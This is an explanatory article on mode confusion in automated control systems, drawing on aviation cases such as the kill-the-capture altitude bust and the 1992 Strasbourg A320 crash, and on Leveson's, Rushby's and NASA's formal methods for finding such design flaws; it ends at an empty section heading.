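# Mode confusion in automated control systems: how Leveson, Rushby, and Bredereke and Lankenau analysed it, and what their methods offer for AI-assisted operation

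## What modes are and how operators lose track of them

Mode confusion is a mismatch between how an automated system behaves in its different modes and how its operator believes it behaves. It can lead a pilot, driver or plant operator to give a command that would be right in one mode but does something unwanted in the active one. Psychologists described the problem first in computers and then in airliner cockpits. Between 1997 and 2005, several computer scientists developed ways for engineers to look for it in a design before anyone operates the finished system. They were Nancy Leveson, who works on software safety; John Rushby of SRI International, a research institute in California; and Jan Bredereke and Axel Lankenau of the University of Bremen.

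In many word processors, the Insert key switches between an inserting mode, where a new letter pushes the rest of the line to the right, and an overtyping mode, where the new letter replaces the one already there. *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods* (Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl, 2003) follows Leveson in defining a mode as a set of system behaviours that excludes the others. The program either inserts or overtypes, so the same keystroke can have different effects depending on the mode.

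Suppose a writer reaching for Backspace accidentally presses Insert, then goes back to add a missing word to an earlier sentence. The new word overwrites the text after it. This is a mode error, an action that suits the mode the operator believes is active but not the actual one. The idea goes back to the cognitive scientist Donald Norman, who in *Design rules based on analyses of human error* (1983) studied slips, in which a person's intention is right but the result does not match it. According to the summary in O'Reilly's *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules*, his remedy for mode errors was better feedback that clearly shows the user what state the system is in.

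Feedback does not help everyone equally, because people interpret it through a mental model, the internal picture of the system that they use to predict what it will do next. A writer who knows about overtyping but has lost track of whether it is on needs only to glance at the indicator on the screen. A writer who has never heard of overtyping, and whose mental model is that typing always adds text, also has mode confusion but will not understand the indicator.

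Automation surprise is a wider term than mode confusion and covers any case in which an automated system behaves differently from how its operator expects. Mode confusion is one of several causes. A faulty sensor, for example, can make an autopilot descend even when every mode is what the pilot thinks it is. Authors have not always distinguished the two terms. Joshi and colleagues treat "automation surprises" as a more general name for the same phenomenon. In *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, Bredereke and Lankenau (2004) wrote that it was still unclear what a mode confusion is after more than a decade of research, and then offered a formal definition.

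### When the machine changes mode by itself

A word processor in the wrong mode stays in it until someone presses a key, and the user can see the mistake on the screen with each letter typed. An airliner's autopilot can change modes by itself. The pilot sets targets and watches while the autopilot flies, an arrangement that engineers call supervisory control. Vakil and Hansman (2000), in *Analysis of Complexity Evolution Management and Human Performance Issues*, find the same arrangement in nuclear power plants, process control and air traffic control. To carry out a climb or an approach, the autopilot has to pass through several modes, and it changes from one to the next when the aircraft reaches a certain height or speed or picks up a radio signal. A mode change that the automation makes without an explicit command from the operator is called an indirect mode change, and it can cause a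 pilot who hasn't touched anything to lose track of the mode.

Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied airline crews in the 1990s, extended Norman's idea to this setting. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) report that pilots ask questions about their own aircraft such as "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" On their evidence, surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, the pilot's mental model has gaps, and the feedback about what the automation is doing and will do next is weak. They also found that crews seldom discover the misunderstanding from the displays. Crews usually discover it when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying past the point where it should have begun to descend, and by then there may be little time to recover.

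### Kill-the-capture

The standard example in this literature is the "kill-the-capture bust". Pilots call flying through an assigned altitude a "bust". This one happened in a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Everett Palmer named it and described it as one of five cases in which an aircraft strayed from its assigned altitude. Rushby (2002) retells it in detail in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*.

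The story involves four of the autopilot's pitch modes, which govern climb and descent. In vertical speed mode (VERT SPD), the aircraft climbs at a rate the pilot sets, such as 2,000 feet a minute. In indicated air speed mode (IAS), it climbs at whatever rate keeps the air speed at a chosen value. Neither mode ends the climb by itself. Altitude hold (ALT HLD) keeps the aircraft at its present altitude. The autopilot automatically enters altitude capture (ALT CAP), a short mode between climbing and altitude hold, when the aircraft nears its target altitude, and levels it off smoothly.

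It does so only if the target altitude is armed. An armed mode is not yet controlling the aircraft but will take effect when a condition is met, in this case when the aircraft nears the altitude the pilot has dialled in. While the altitude is armed, a window on the display of active and armed modes shows ALT. This is confusing because armed ALT is different from active ALT CAP, and the autopilot disarms ALT as soon as it enters ALT CAP.

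The crew had just broken off a landing approach and levelled off at 2,100 feet when air traffic control cleared them to climb to 5,000 feet and stay there. The captain set the target altitude to 5,000 feet, which armed ALT, selected VERT SPD at about 2,000 feet a minute, and set the autothrottle to hold 256 knots. At 3,500 feet, the captain called for flaps up. At 4,000 feet, the captain called for the slats to be retracted and pressed the IAS button. The pitch mode changed to IAS and ALT stayed armed, so the aircraft was still set to level off at 5,000 feet.

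Three seconds later the autopilot switched to ALT CAP by itself, and the window that had read ALT went blank. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute. This switched the autopilot from ALT CAP to VERT SPD. With no altitude armed and no capture in progress, the autopilot would no longer end the climb. The aircraft went through 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet a minute. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said, then pressed ALT HLD and switched off the autothrottle. The aircraft levelled at about 5,500 feet with the altitude warning sounding repeatedly.

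The captain's diagnosis was wrong. The altitude had armed, and the autopilot had begun to capture it; turning the wheel cancelled the capture. A fraction of a second earlier the same movement would have altered only the rate of climb, and the aircraft would still have levelled at 5,000 feet. So the turn of the wheel was a mode error, right for IAS with ALT armed and wrong for ALT CAP. A slide on the event, *Palmer's Kill the Capture Event*, adds that the pilot wanted a gentler level-off and looked at the altimeter and the mode display before reaching for the wheel. The mode changed while the hand was on its way. (How 4,000 feet a minute could be gentler is not obvious, unless the climb in IAS had been steeper still.)

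No annunciation, the display or sound that tells operators which modes are active or armed, could have prevented the turn of the wheel, because a tenth of a second is too short for anyone to notice a change on a display and stop a movement. There was time afterwards to tell the captain that the climb no longer had a limit, since the last 900 feet or so take nearly a quarter of a minute at the new rate. The display showed only a blank where ALT had been. In Bredereke and Lankenau's shorter account, the captain's vertical speed adjustment disarmed the capture. This omits the autopilot's part, which was to disarm ALT before the captain turned the wheel.

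### Strasbourg

On 20 January 1992 an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter flew into a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The crew had planned a different approach and changed it late, when the controller warned them of a delay. Radar guidance then brought the aircraft in to the left of the approach line, and the pilots had to correct their course, extend the flaps and landing gear and start the descent almost at once. They started the descent in the right place, and according to the French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the aircraft should have lost about 800 feet a minute. Instead it lost 3,300 feet a minute, at night and in cloud, and hit the mountain about 45 seconds into the descent.

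The A320 gave its pilots two ways to command a descent, according to *Airbus A320-111*, an account by the FAA, the American aviation regulator. In vertical speed mode the pilot dialled a rate in feet per minute, and in flight path angle mode a slope in degrees. The two modes shared one knob and one window, and a push-button switched between them. A label near the number showed which mode was active. The window gave vertical speed in hundreds of feet per minute, so "-33" meant 3,300 feet a minute, while "-3.3" meant a slope of 3.3 degrees, which the captain had calculated for this approach. At normal approach speed, that slope comes to the 800 feet a minute that the procedure required, so a missing decimal point made the descent four times as steep as it should have been.

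No recorder had stored what the window displayed. The investigating commission concluded from the recorded flight data and simulations that the autopilot was "almost certainly" in vertical speed mode throughout the descent, but it could not establish with certainty why. It rated two explanations as "quite probable". In the first, the pilots believed they had selected flight path angle and dialled 33 to get 3.3 degrees, but had either forgotten to press the button or pressed the one that switches the altitude reading between feet and metres. In the second, they knew they were in vertical speed mode but dialled 33 because that was the number from the briefing. The commission thought a fault in the control panel was improbable but could not rule it out.

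Retellings tend to leave out the doubt about whether the crew confused the two modes. Bredereke and Lankenau present the mix-up as fact and give the reading as "3.3". The FAA says the investigators called the inadvertent selection "highly probable", which is stronger than the commission's own wording. The doubt affects how the error is classified, because the pilots made a mode error if they thought the wrong mode was active, but a different kind of slip if they knew the mode and carried over a number that belonged to another one. In the second case, a more prominent mode label would have given them no new information. After the accident, the window was changed to show vertical speed with all its digits, as "-3300", which helps in both cases. On either explanation, the autopilot stayed in the mode where the crew had left it, so Strasbourg is closer to the Insert key than to kill-the-capture.

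The commission gave at least as much attention to why neither pilot noticed a descent at four times the proper rate. The two men hardly spoke, and they skipped the checks of height against distance that the procedure required. Both were watching the sideways correction, and both were new to the aircraft, with 162 and 61 hours on it. Air Inter had not fitted a ground proximity warning. The commission judged the display of the vertical path good enough for normal flight but too weak to alert a crew who had set the path wrongly. *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 2007) reports a simulator trial in which 10 of 12 airline pilots also missed the same substitution until the aircraft was well off its path.

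The commission found at least two earlier incidents, in different countries, that closely matched its mode-error explanation, and the manufacturer had not known about either. One airline had already forbidden its crews to use flight path angle mode because it did not want to pay for the extra training. From the reported incidents, the commission estimated that an error of this kind goes undetected for some time about once in every 100,000 flying hours, and it cautioned that such figures are always too low.

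### Early counts

Two numbers from the 1990s recur in papers on mode confusion. The first comes from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who searched the Aviation Safety Reporting System, an American scheme under which crews report problems voluntarily and with some protection from punishment. Vakil and Hansman describe the search, which covered 1990 to 1994 and used keywords such as "mode", "capture", "arm" and "annunciation". It returned 300 reports, of which 184 concerned flight crews and automation. Later papers, including one by Joshi and colleagues, cite these as 184 incidents of mode awareness problems, which is too narrow because they include plain typing mistakes in the flight computer. Programming errors were among the most common categories, along with mode transition problems and insufficient understanding of the automation. Nearly 63 per cent involved the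 vertical path or the speed, as kill-the-capture and Strasbourg both did.

The other number comes from a survey by Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation (BASI), which 1,268 airline pilots in the Asia-Pacific region answered. According to BASI's *Advanced Technology Aircraft Safety Survey Report*, the bureau had begun to study automated airliners because of problems that included wrong mode selections. Joshi and colleagues, who date the survey's publication to 1999, report that 73 per cent had at some time inadvertently selected a wrong mode, and 61 per cent agreed that some things about the automation still took them by surprise.

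Both figures show that the trouble was common, but neither is a rate. Voluntary reports depend on who chooses to write, and the 73 per cent includes pilots who once pressed the wrong button and corrected it a second later as well as those who flew on for a minute in the wrong mode. The trouble also varies across an autopilot's functions. When Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, asked 202 airline pilots to explain five unexpected behaviours, the share of complete and correct answers ranged from 19 to 86 per cent depending on the behaviour. This range suggests that the trouble comes from particular features of the design, which an engineer can look for.

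### State machines and model checking

To look for them systematically, the engineer needs a description of the system that a computer can work through. One such description is a state machine, which consists of a set of states and the events that move the system from one to another. Three states are enough to describe the crucial seconds of kill-the-capture if we leave out the final level-off.

| State | The aircraft nears the chosen altitude | The captain turns the vertical speed wheel |
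|---|---|---|
| Climbing, altitude armed | goes to "capturing" | no change of state |
| Capturing | no change of state | goes to "climbing, nothing armed" |
| Climbing, nothing armed | no change of state | no change of state |

Turning the wheel is harmless in the top row of the table, but in the middle row it removes the limit on the climb. Rushby argues that the table doesn't need altitudes or speeds, and it contains none, because the question is only which mode follows which, and knowing whether the aircraft is near its target is enough to answer that.

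Model checking automatically searches every reachable state of such a machine for one that breaks a stated property. An invariant is a condition that must hold in every reachable state. Here it could be that an aircraft that starts its climb with an altitude armed never ends up climbing with nothing armed. The program begins in the top row and tries both events. Turning the wheel leads to no new state, and nearing the altitude leads to "capturing". From there it tries both events again, finds that turning the wheel leads to "climbing, nothing armed", and prints the path that broke the invariant, which is nearing the altitude and then turning the wheel. Anyone can check three states by eye, but Rushby reports that the tool he used routinely handles hardware and communication designs with tens of millions of reachable states.

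The model has to be simplified, because one that tracked every foot of altitude would have too many states to search. A model that leaves the numbers out may allow sequences that are physically impossible, so some of the alarms are false. Rushby accepts this limitation because test pilots in a simulator can try only a small fraction of the possible sequences. He notes that in other fields, a complete search of a simplified model has generally found more faults than a partial search of the real system. He proposes this kind of search as an addition to experiments with pilots, not a replacement.

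An analyst can write down a mental model as a state machine too and compare it with the system's. Bredereke and Lankenau give a small example in which the machine has four modes and the user's mental model has three. For one sequence of four inputs, the two produce identical outputs. In another, the second input puts the machine into the mode that the user's model lacks, but the outputs still match until the fourth input. Similarly, the autopilot in the simulator departed from what the captain expected just above 4,000 feet, but the captain noticed nothing wrong until the altimeter passed 5,000.

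## Leveson's method: searching a specification for design features that cause mode errors

In Leveson's method, an engineer writes a precise description of the automation and searches it for features that tend to make the automation behave differently from what operators expect. The engineer then changes the automation, the display or the training, and can do all of this before the automation is built. Leveson began publishing the method in 1997 at the University of Washington and continued the work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

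### Controllers and their models

The method draws on control engineering, where a controller is a person or machine that steers a process by giving commands and checking the results. To choose a command, the controller needs a model of how the process behaves and what state it is in now. *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, which Leveson co-wrote with Rodriguez, Zimmerman and others in 2000, points out that this model can be in a computer's control logic or in a person's head, and that feedback keeps it up to date. A pilot using an autopilot needs two models, one of the aircraft and one of the autopilot, because the pilot controls the aircraft by commanding the autopilot.

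An accident can follow when a controller acts on a model that does not match the system. The model may have been wrong or incomplete from the start, as with the writer who has never heard of overtyping, or it may have been right until poor feedback let it go out of date. The captain in kill-the-capture knew the aircraft's height, its speed and the altitude at which it should level off, but had the wrong model of the autopilot. In a cockpit with two pilots and several computers, all their models must agree with one another and with the aircraft.

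Leveson and four colleagues set out the basic ideas in a 1997 workshop paper, *Analyzing Software Specifications for Mode Confusion Potential*, which defined mode confusion errors as the result of "divergent controller models". Bredereke and Lankenau object that the paper does not define "divergent" precisely. Two models might diverge because they allow different sequences of events, or because one can refuse an event that the other would accept. They also think the definition is too broad. An operator who knows that the system may do either of two things, and that it is impossible to predict which, has a model that differs from the system's, but neither outcome will surprise them.

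The 1997 paper that gives Leveson's definition of a mode also divides modes into three kinds. A supervisory mode determines where the controller's instructions come from. Rodriguez's master's thesis (2000), also called *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, gives the example of a flight control computer that can take instructions either from the flight management computer or directly from the pilot, and may have to behave differently in each case. A component operating mode, which Rodriguez calls a control mode, describes how the controller itself is behaving. VERT SPD and ALT CAP are examples. A controlled-system operating mode describes what the aircraft is doing, such as taking off, cruising or landing.

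Pilots can be right about one kind of mode and wrong about another. For example, they may know that the aircraft is descending and that the autopilot is holding a set speed, but not that this speed now comes from the flight management computer instead of the dial in front of them. Rodriguez argues that an analyst who writes supervisory modes into the specification can look for this kind of confusion directly.

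### Six features to look for

The same paper listed six features of a design that can lead to mode confusion, drawing on Sarter and Woods's studies of airline crews.

The first is an ambiguous interface, which Rodriguez describes in two forms. The computer may interpret an entry differently from how the operator meant it, as it did at Strasbourg if the crew dialled 33 believing they were setting a slope. It may also show the same output for several conditions. Leveson's 2011 book *Engineering a Safer World* gives an example from the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses. One of its error messages meant that the dose was either too low or too high, and the operator could not tell which.

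A system behaves inconsistently when similar tasks call for different actions. For example, a program might show a warning before it discards unsaved text but discard unsaved drawings without one. People who have learned from the text editor that closing a window is safe will eventually lose a drawing. Inconsistency makes a system harder to learn. It also leads to wrong mental models, because people reasonably apply a rule that has worked before.

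Indirect mode changes are on the list because the operator cannot connect them with any action of their own. One example is the autopilot's switch to ALT CAP. These changes are comparatively easy to find in a specification because their conditions include things like height and speed but no operator action.

Lack of appropriate feedback covers displays that leave out something the operator needs to know. *Engineering a Safer World* describes a launch control system, then being designed for NASA, in which operators could temporarily switch off the alarms. The display did not show that the alarms were off, so an operator starting a shift could not have known. This is a hidden mode, one that changes how the system responds but does not appear on the display. In another of the book's examples, a plant replaced an old alarm panel with a digital one. The old panel went blank when it failed, which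 everyone noticed, but the new screens froze and kept showing the last readings. People are poor at noticing when something fails to appear, so the blank window in kill-the-capture was a weak signal.

Operator authority limits stop the automation from carrying out an operator's commands. Designers usually add them for safety, as interlocks that block dangerous commands or enforce a safe order of steps. For example, a car may not respond when its driver tries to select reverse at motorway speed. Rodriguez worries that an extreme situation may require a manoeuvre the designer has prohibited, and he refers to cases in which pilots fought their automation for control of the aircraft. A limit can also confuse an operator in an ordinary situation, because a command that worked a minute ago now does nothing.

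The last feature is an unintended side effect, where an action does what the operator wanted but also does something else. For example, when the captain turned the vertical speed wheel, it changed the rate of climb but also cancelled the capture.

Kill-the-capture therefore appears under three of the six headings: indirect mode changes, lack of feedback and unintended side effects. Bredereke and Lankenau call the classification phenomenological, meaning that it groups mode confusions by how they look and not by what causes them. That is fair, but it also makes the list usable by an engineer who has a specification and no pilots, because features such as a mode change that needs no command are written in the specification. The cause of a mode confusion lies partly in what somebody believes, which the engineer cannot see.

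In the paper that retells kill-the-capture, Rushby describes the list as still evolving and says it has about 15 items. Rodriguez and colleagues still listed six categories in 2000, so the 15 items are probably specific criteria that the group had worked out within those categories. For example, under ambiguous interfaces, Rodriguez cites Leveson's rule that the display must indicate any mode that affects how the computer interprets the operator's entries.

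### Writing the specification

To search for these features, an engineer needs a description of the system that is exact enough to analyse and plain enough for a pilot or a human-factors expert to check. Leveson's group wrote theirs in SpecTRM-RL, the requirements language of SpecTRM (Specification Tools and Requirements Methodology). It is a black-box specification, which describes how a system's visible outputs depend on its visible inputs, but not how the program computes them. This suits the study of mode confusion because operators also see only the inputs and outputs.

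The notation describes a state machine, like the three-state table for kill-the-capture but much larger. A specification has four parts, which cover the supervisory modes, the control modes, a model of the controlled process that the controller has to infer from its measurements, and the inputs and outputs. Every state variable must have "unknown" as a possible value. The controller uses this value at startup and after certain mode changes, so that it has to take fresh readings before relying on its model.

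The engineer writes the conditions for each output or change of state as an AND/OR table. The example below, from Rodriguez's model of a flight management system, gives the conditions under which the system uses its climb target as the target altitude. "Airmass Ascent" and "Climb Intermediate Level" are two of the system's procedures for managing a climb.

| Condition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
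| The procedure is Airmass Ascent | T | T | – | – |
| The procedure is Climb Intermediate Level | – | – | T | T |
| The flight phase is takeoff | T | – | T | – |
| The flight phase is climb | – | T | – | T |

T means the condition must be true, F (used in other tables) means it must be false, and a dash means it does not matter. A column holds if every entry in it is satisfied, and the table holds if at least one column does. Column 1 covers an aircraft taking off under Airmass Ascent, and column 4 covers one climbing under Climb Intermediate Level. This table would be shorter in English, as "either procedure, during takeoff or climb", but the table for one of the speed settings has ten rows and six columns, and a sentence with that many ands and ors would be very hard to read correctly.

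In the full notation, each table separates conditions on control modes from all other conditions. Rodriguez reports that this separation helped expose errors in the specification, especially omissions. He says the group values readability so highly because, in its experience, human experts rather than automated tools find most of the significant errors in a complex system's formal specification.

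Leveson and Palmer (1997), in *Designing automation to reduce operator errors*, also argue that the analysis needs no extra modelling because it works directly on the requirements specification. This holds for a project that writes its requirements in SpecTRM from the beginning. Rodriguez's team had to translate a plain-English document into a model, which he estimates took about eight person-months. The students who built the model were new to both the modelling language and the aircraft, and he thinks better tools would have shortened the work considerably.

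### Kill-the-capture, analysed by hand

Leveson and Palmer tried the method on kill-the-capture, a problem that Palmer had named and pilots had often reported to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. According to Rushby's detailed account, they wrote a formal specification of the relevant parts of the MD-88 autopilot and searched it by hand for mode changes that need no input from the pilot.

They found the switch to ALT CAP, which also disarms ALT and so makes a later change of pitch mode dangerous. Nothing had broken and the autopilot did what its designers had specified, so Rodriguez and colleagues call the cause a flaw in the software requirements.

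Leveson and Palmer proposed two changes. The autopilot should disarm ALT only when it enters altitude hold, rather than when it enters ALT CAP. When the aircraft reaches the chosen altitude, the autopilot should enter altitude hold if ALT is armed. The original design required it to be in ALT CAP. With these changes, ALT CAP becomes a way of flying the last part of the climb, and the instruction to stop at 5,000 feet stays in force until the aircraft reaches that altitude.

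The repair changes one entry in the three-state table. Turning the wheel while the autopilot is capturing the altitude now leads back to "climbing, altitude armed" instead of to "climbing, nothing armed", so the autopilot can begin to capture the altitude again.

The repaired autopilot may return to ALT CAP too readily, as Leveson and Palmer noted. If the captain turns the wheel during a capture, the autopilot goes to VERT SPD. But the aircraft is still close to 5,000 feet and ALT is still armed, so the conditions for ALT CAP still hold and the autopilot goes straight back. A pilot who kept adjusting the wheel would send it back and forth between the two modes. Leveson and Palmer called this "ping-ponging" and suggested that the design might need hysteresis, a deliberate gap between the condition for switching one way and the condition for switching back. A thermostat that turns the heating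 on at 19 degrees and off at 21 has the same kind of gap. They also warned that the repair "may violate other goals or desired behaviors of the autoflight system", which its designers would have to judge. Rushby's automated analysis later found a new surprise in the repaired design.

The exercise also changed the method. The switch from ALT CAP to altitude hold at the end of a climb is another indirect mode change, but it does no harm because the pilot is waiting for the aircraft to level off. A search for indirect changes finds both this switch and the dangerous one, and nothing in the autopilot's specification distinguishes them, because the difference lies in what the pilot expects. Leveson and Palmer had to add that themselves, by proposing that pilots see arming an altitude as the cause of eventually reaching it and staying there. Looking back on the study, Rodriguez and colleagues conclude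 that the formal specification "was not enough". To identify errors of this kind, the analyst also needs a simple model of how the automation looks to the person using it.

### A flight management system

Rodriguez and colleagues took up this conclusion in a larger study of a flight management system, which plans a flight and calculates the heights, speeds and thrust settings that the autopilot then follows. They modelled the part that controls vertical flight, which Rodriguez describes as one of the most common sources of mode confusion in pilots' reports, and concentrated on the descent.

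They based the example on the MD-11, a long-range airliner, but made up much of the information because they did not know enough about the real design or the reasons behind it. They warn readers not to apply any of their findings to the actual aircraft.

The study used three models. The user model describes how the pilot expects the automation to behave, and the group took it mainly from the MD-11 pilot's guide. The task model breaks the pilot's work into steps, down to single key presses, radio calls and display cues. The automation model is the black-box specification in SpecTRM-RL. The group drew the user and task models as boxes and arrows, with the relevant displays alongside, so a reader could follow a descent through all of them at once.

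Rodriguez and colleagues modelled only the behaviour that a pilot relies on and the steps that a task requires. They did not try to describe what goes on in a pilot's mind, whereas Denis Javaux, another researcher working on mode confusion at the time, tried to do so with a state machine for the pilot's mental model. They also had doubts about expensive simulator trials, the usual way of studying operators' tasks. A trial may well miss dangerous errors because they are rare and depend on the situation, and because people change how they use automation over time. Rodriguez and colleagues still considered trials necessary for learning what people find usable.

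The group then compared the task model with the user model to look for the six features, and the user model with the specification to look for places where the pilot's guide differed from the design. They considered all six features but published examples of only two, indirect mode changes and inconsistent behaviour.

The indirect mode change occurs when the aircraft descends too fast. On a normal descent, the system keeps the aircraft on a path it calculated in advance. If the speed rises more than five knots above its target, the message "ADD DRAG" appears on the navigation display and the pilot is supposed to extend the speed brakes. A speed limit also applies below a certain altitude. If the aircraft is still exceeding that limit when it is 750 feet above that altitude, the system displays a message about the limit on the control display unit (the small screen and keypad pilots use to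 program the system), makes the speed-limit altitude its new target and stops the descent. Its mode has now changed from Descent Path to Descent Path Overspeed. When the speed has fallen to three knots below the limit, the system clears the message and resumes the descent.

With a limit of 250 knots below 10,000 feet, for example, the system would intervene at 10,750 feet to level the aircraft off, then resume the descent at 247 knots. The pilot commands neither change. The flight mode annunciator, the display where pilots check which modes are active, does not change, and the only announcement is a message that appears on another screen and later disappears. A pilot who did not connect the message with the level-off would see the aircraft stop descending and then start again for no apparent reason.

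As a partial remedy, the group suggested adding two announcements, "Stop Descent" and "Begin Descent". The mode would still change by itself, but the pilot would be more likely to know that it had. They left decisions about a real design to human-factors experts.

Rodriguez traced the weak feedback to how the specification was organised. The entry for the overspeed mode did not mention any display. The conditions for the "ADD DRAG" message mentioned the overspeed mode, but they were in a different part of the document, so an engineer reading about the mode could not tell whether the pilot would be informed. Many of the other state variables also broke Leveson's rule about announcing modes. Rodriguez sketched a short program that would collect every table mentioning a given mode, an early step towards the automated searches by other researchers.

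The second example concerns the messages "ADD DRAG" and "REDUCE DRAG". "REDUCE DRAG" appears if the speed falls more than five knots below the target. Only "ADD DRAG" requires the pilot to act, although the two messages look like a matching pair of instructions. After "REDUCE DRAG" the pilot can wait, because the system will add thrust by itself if the speed drops to ten knots below the target. This inconsistency appears as an asymmetry in the group's diagrams, where only the "ADD DRAG" branch has a step for the pilot. A pilot who has often seen the system correct the speed after "REDUCE DRAG" might come to expect the same after "ADD DRAG". The speed would then continue to rise, and the aircraft could enter the overspeed mode.

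Comparing the specification with the pilot's guide revealed a different sort of problem at the start of descent. The system has an Early Descent procedure for aircraft that start down before they reach the calculated path. The specification allows this procedure only while the vertical guidance is in its "profile" setting. According to the guide, the profile disengages automatically as soon as the pilot selects a lower altitude and a vertical speed. If both documents described the same aircraft, a pilot who had learned from the guide would expect the profile to be off during a procedure that requires it to be on. The display shows whether the profile is engaged but omits the other factors that can affect this, so the pilot could see that it had changed but not why.

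The invented material weakens this finding most. The guide was real but the design was partly invented, so the disagreement between them may have come from the group's own guesses. The overspeed and drag examples are less affected because they depend on how the modelled design behaves, not on whether two documents match. In all of these cases, the study is evidence that the comparison can reveal such a conflict, but not that MD-11 pilots ever faced one.

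Rodriguez and colleagues would have preferred the opposite order. They thought a design team should write the user model first and derive the automation, the pilot's tasks and the training material from it. The documents would then agree from the start, so nobody would have to check them against each other at the end.

### How far a checklist can be trusted

The group treated a flagged feature as a reason to look more closely. They wrote of "potential" for mode confusion and left human-factors experts to judge whether pilots would really be confused. No pilots took part in the 2000 study. Many flags will also concern features that the system needs. An autopilot that never changed mode by itself would leave the pilot to command every stage of every level-off, which is much of the work that airlines bought it to do. The number of flags is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a design is,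 and the list has no weights to help an engineer decide which flags to deal with first.

A design with no flags may still confuse people. Leveson and her colleagues built the list from problems that researchers had already seen in cockpits, and it kept growing, which suggests that the early versions had gaps. Rodriguez and colleagues compared it with a separate set of criteria by Asaf Degani, who had developed his own models of human-machine interaction, and judged his criteria to be a subset of theirs. That is mildly reassuring, although it is their own assessment and both lists draw mainly on aviation.

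Adding a user model helps with some of these problems, though how well it works depends on where the model comes from. A model taken from a pilot's guide describes what pilots ought to expect, but pilots forget parts of the guide and learn things from experience that it does not contain. Leveson's group has continued to work on wrong mental models within STPA, her broader method of hazard analysis. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) adapts STPA to this problem.

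The two case studies also leave open how well the method finds unknown flaws. Leveson and Palmer analysed an error that Palmer had already seen happen and explained, so they knew what to look for. Rodriguez presents his thesis as a move from explaining known errors to finding them in advance, and the flight management study comes closer to that. But because its design was partly invented, there were no incident reports to check the results against. A stronger test would give a real system's specification to analysts who did not know its history, then compare the features they flagged with the problems its pilots had reported.

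The method's most practical limit is the size of the specification. Leveson and Palmer examined a small part of one autopilot and, by Rushby's account, still did not report the surprise in their own repair. Rodriguez's model had dozens of state variables, each with its own tables. He found any one part easy to read but, like pilots using the finished system, had trouble keeping an accurate mental model of the whole, which he called "a challenging, if not impossible, task". It was often hard to work out what else a change would affect.

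## Automating the search with theorem provers and model checkers

Rodriguez's program would have collected every table that mentioned a mode, but someone would still have had to read the tables. In 1998, Butler, Miller and colleagues at NASA's Langley Research Center and Rockwell Collins, a maker of aircraft electronics, automated more of the search. In *A Formal Methods Approach to the Analysis of Mode Confusion*, they asked whether Leveson's categories could be written as mathematical formulas. A program could then test a specification against each formula and list the places where the design has the feature that the formula describes.

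Their test case was the mode logic of a flight guidance system for a business jet. Such a system compares the aircraft's position, speed and attitude with what the crew wants and calculates how the aircraft should pitch and roll. The flight director displays the result to the pilots as cues, and the autopilot, when it is on, carries it out. Lateral modes such as heading hold control roll, and vertical modes such as vertical speed control pitch. Rockwell Collins had created the example by combining and simplifying several real systems, so it does not describe any aircraft in service.

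### Trying to prove something false

The group wrote the specification in PVS, a theorem prover developed at SRI International, where Rushby worked. A theorem prover derives the consequences of a specification by applying rules of inference, usually with an expert guiding the proof. Its proofs cover states in general without searching through them, so the number of states does not limit it as it limits a model checker.

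The specification centres on a function that takes the current state and an event and gives the next state. The group asked PVS to prove that indirect mode changes never happen:

For every valid state and every event, if the event is not a crew input, then no mode changes.

Nobody expected the claim that the automation never changes mode by itself to be true. The theorem prover PVS split the claim into cases, proved the ones that hold and left the rest unfinished. Each unfinished case described a situation in which the automation does change mode by itself. In one, the aircraft exceeds its speed limit while the flight director is off, and the system turns the flight director on and selects the ROLL and PITCH modes.

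Requiring states to be "valid" keeps the prover from reporting impossible situations, such as two lateral modes being active at once. The group ruled these out by induction, showing that the system starts in a valid state and that no event leads from a valid state to an invalid one.

Joshi and colleagues call this use of the tools exploration, as opposed to verification, in which an engineer states a property that ought to hold and treats any counterexample as an error to correct. An engineer who is exploring states a property that is probably false in order to find counterexamples, adds each one to the formula as a known exception, and tries the proof again. When the proof succeeds, the exceptions form a complete list of the ways in which the original property fails.

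Miller and Potts (1999), in *Detecting Mode Confusion Through Formal Modeling and Analysis*, completed this process for two properties. They found seven exceptions to the claim that every crew input changes some mode. For example, the system ignores the go-around switch when the aircraft is already in go-around mode (the mode for breaking off a landing). They found three exceptions to the claim about indirect mode changes. The final proof about ignored inputs took just over a minute to run. The group could repeat it after every change to the model, and any new exception would make it fail.

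The lists are complete only under the definitions used to produce them. One of the seven "ignored" inputs is switching on the autopilot outside go-around mode. The system does respond to that, but the formula for a mode change covered the flight director and the lateral and vertical modes, not the autopilot. Another "ignored" input is turning the vertical speed wheel in PITCH mode, which changes the target pitch angle. One of the three indirect changes only records that the navigation mode has been armed for a minimum time, and Miller and Potts thought it probably should not count as a mode change. A small error in a formula can be more serious. The 1998 paper prints the property for ignored inputs with a stray "not", which turns it into the claim that no crew input ever changes a mode.

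A successful proof also does not show that every exception belongs on the list, because the proof still succeeds if an exception is worded too broadly. Lüttgen and Carreno (1999), in *Analyzing Mode Confusion via Model Checking*, rebuilt the same specification in three model checkers and found that the PVS list of ignored inputs had wrongly flagged some situations. They attributed the error to the form of PVS's output. A model checker returns the exact sequence of events that breaks a property, but with PVS the analyst has to work out the condition from an unfinished proof.

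The searches took about two seconds or less because the model was small. It had 242 reachable states and 3,388 transitions, since any of 14 events could occur in each state. A NASA contractor had earlier tried to analyse a variant of the system with one of the same tools, but failed because there were too many states. Lüttgen and Carreno suspected that this was largely due to how the contractor had built the model.

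### Twenty-one ways into ROLL

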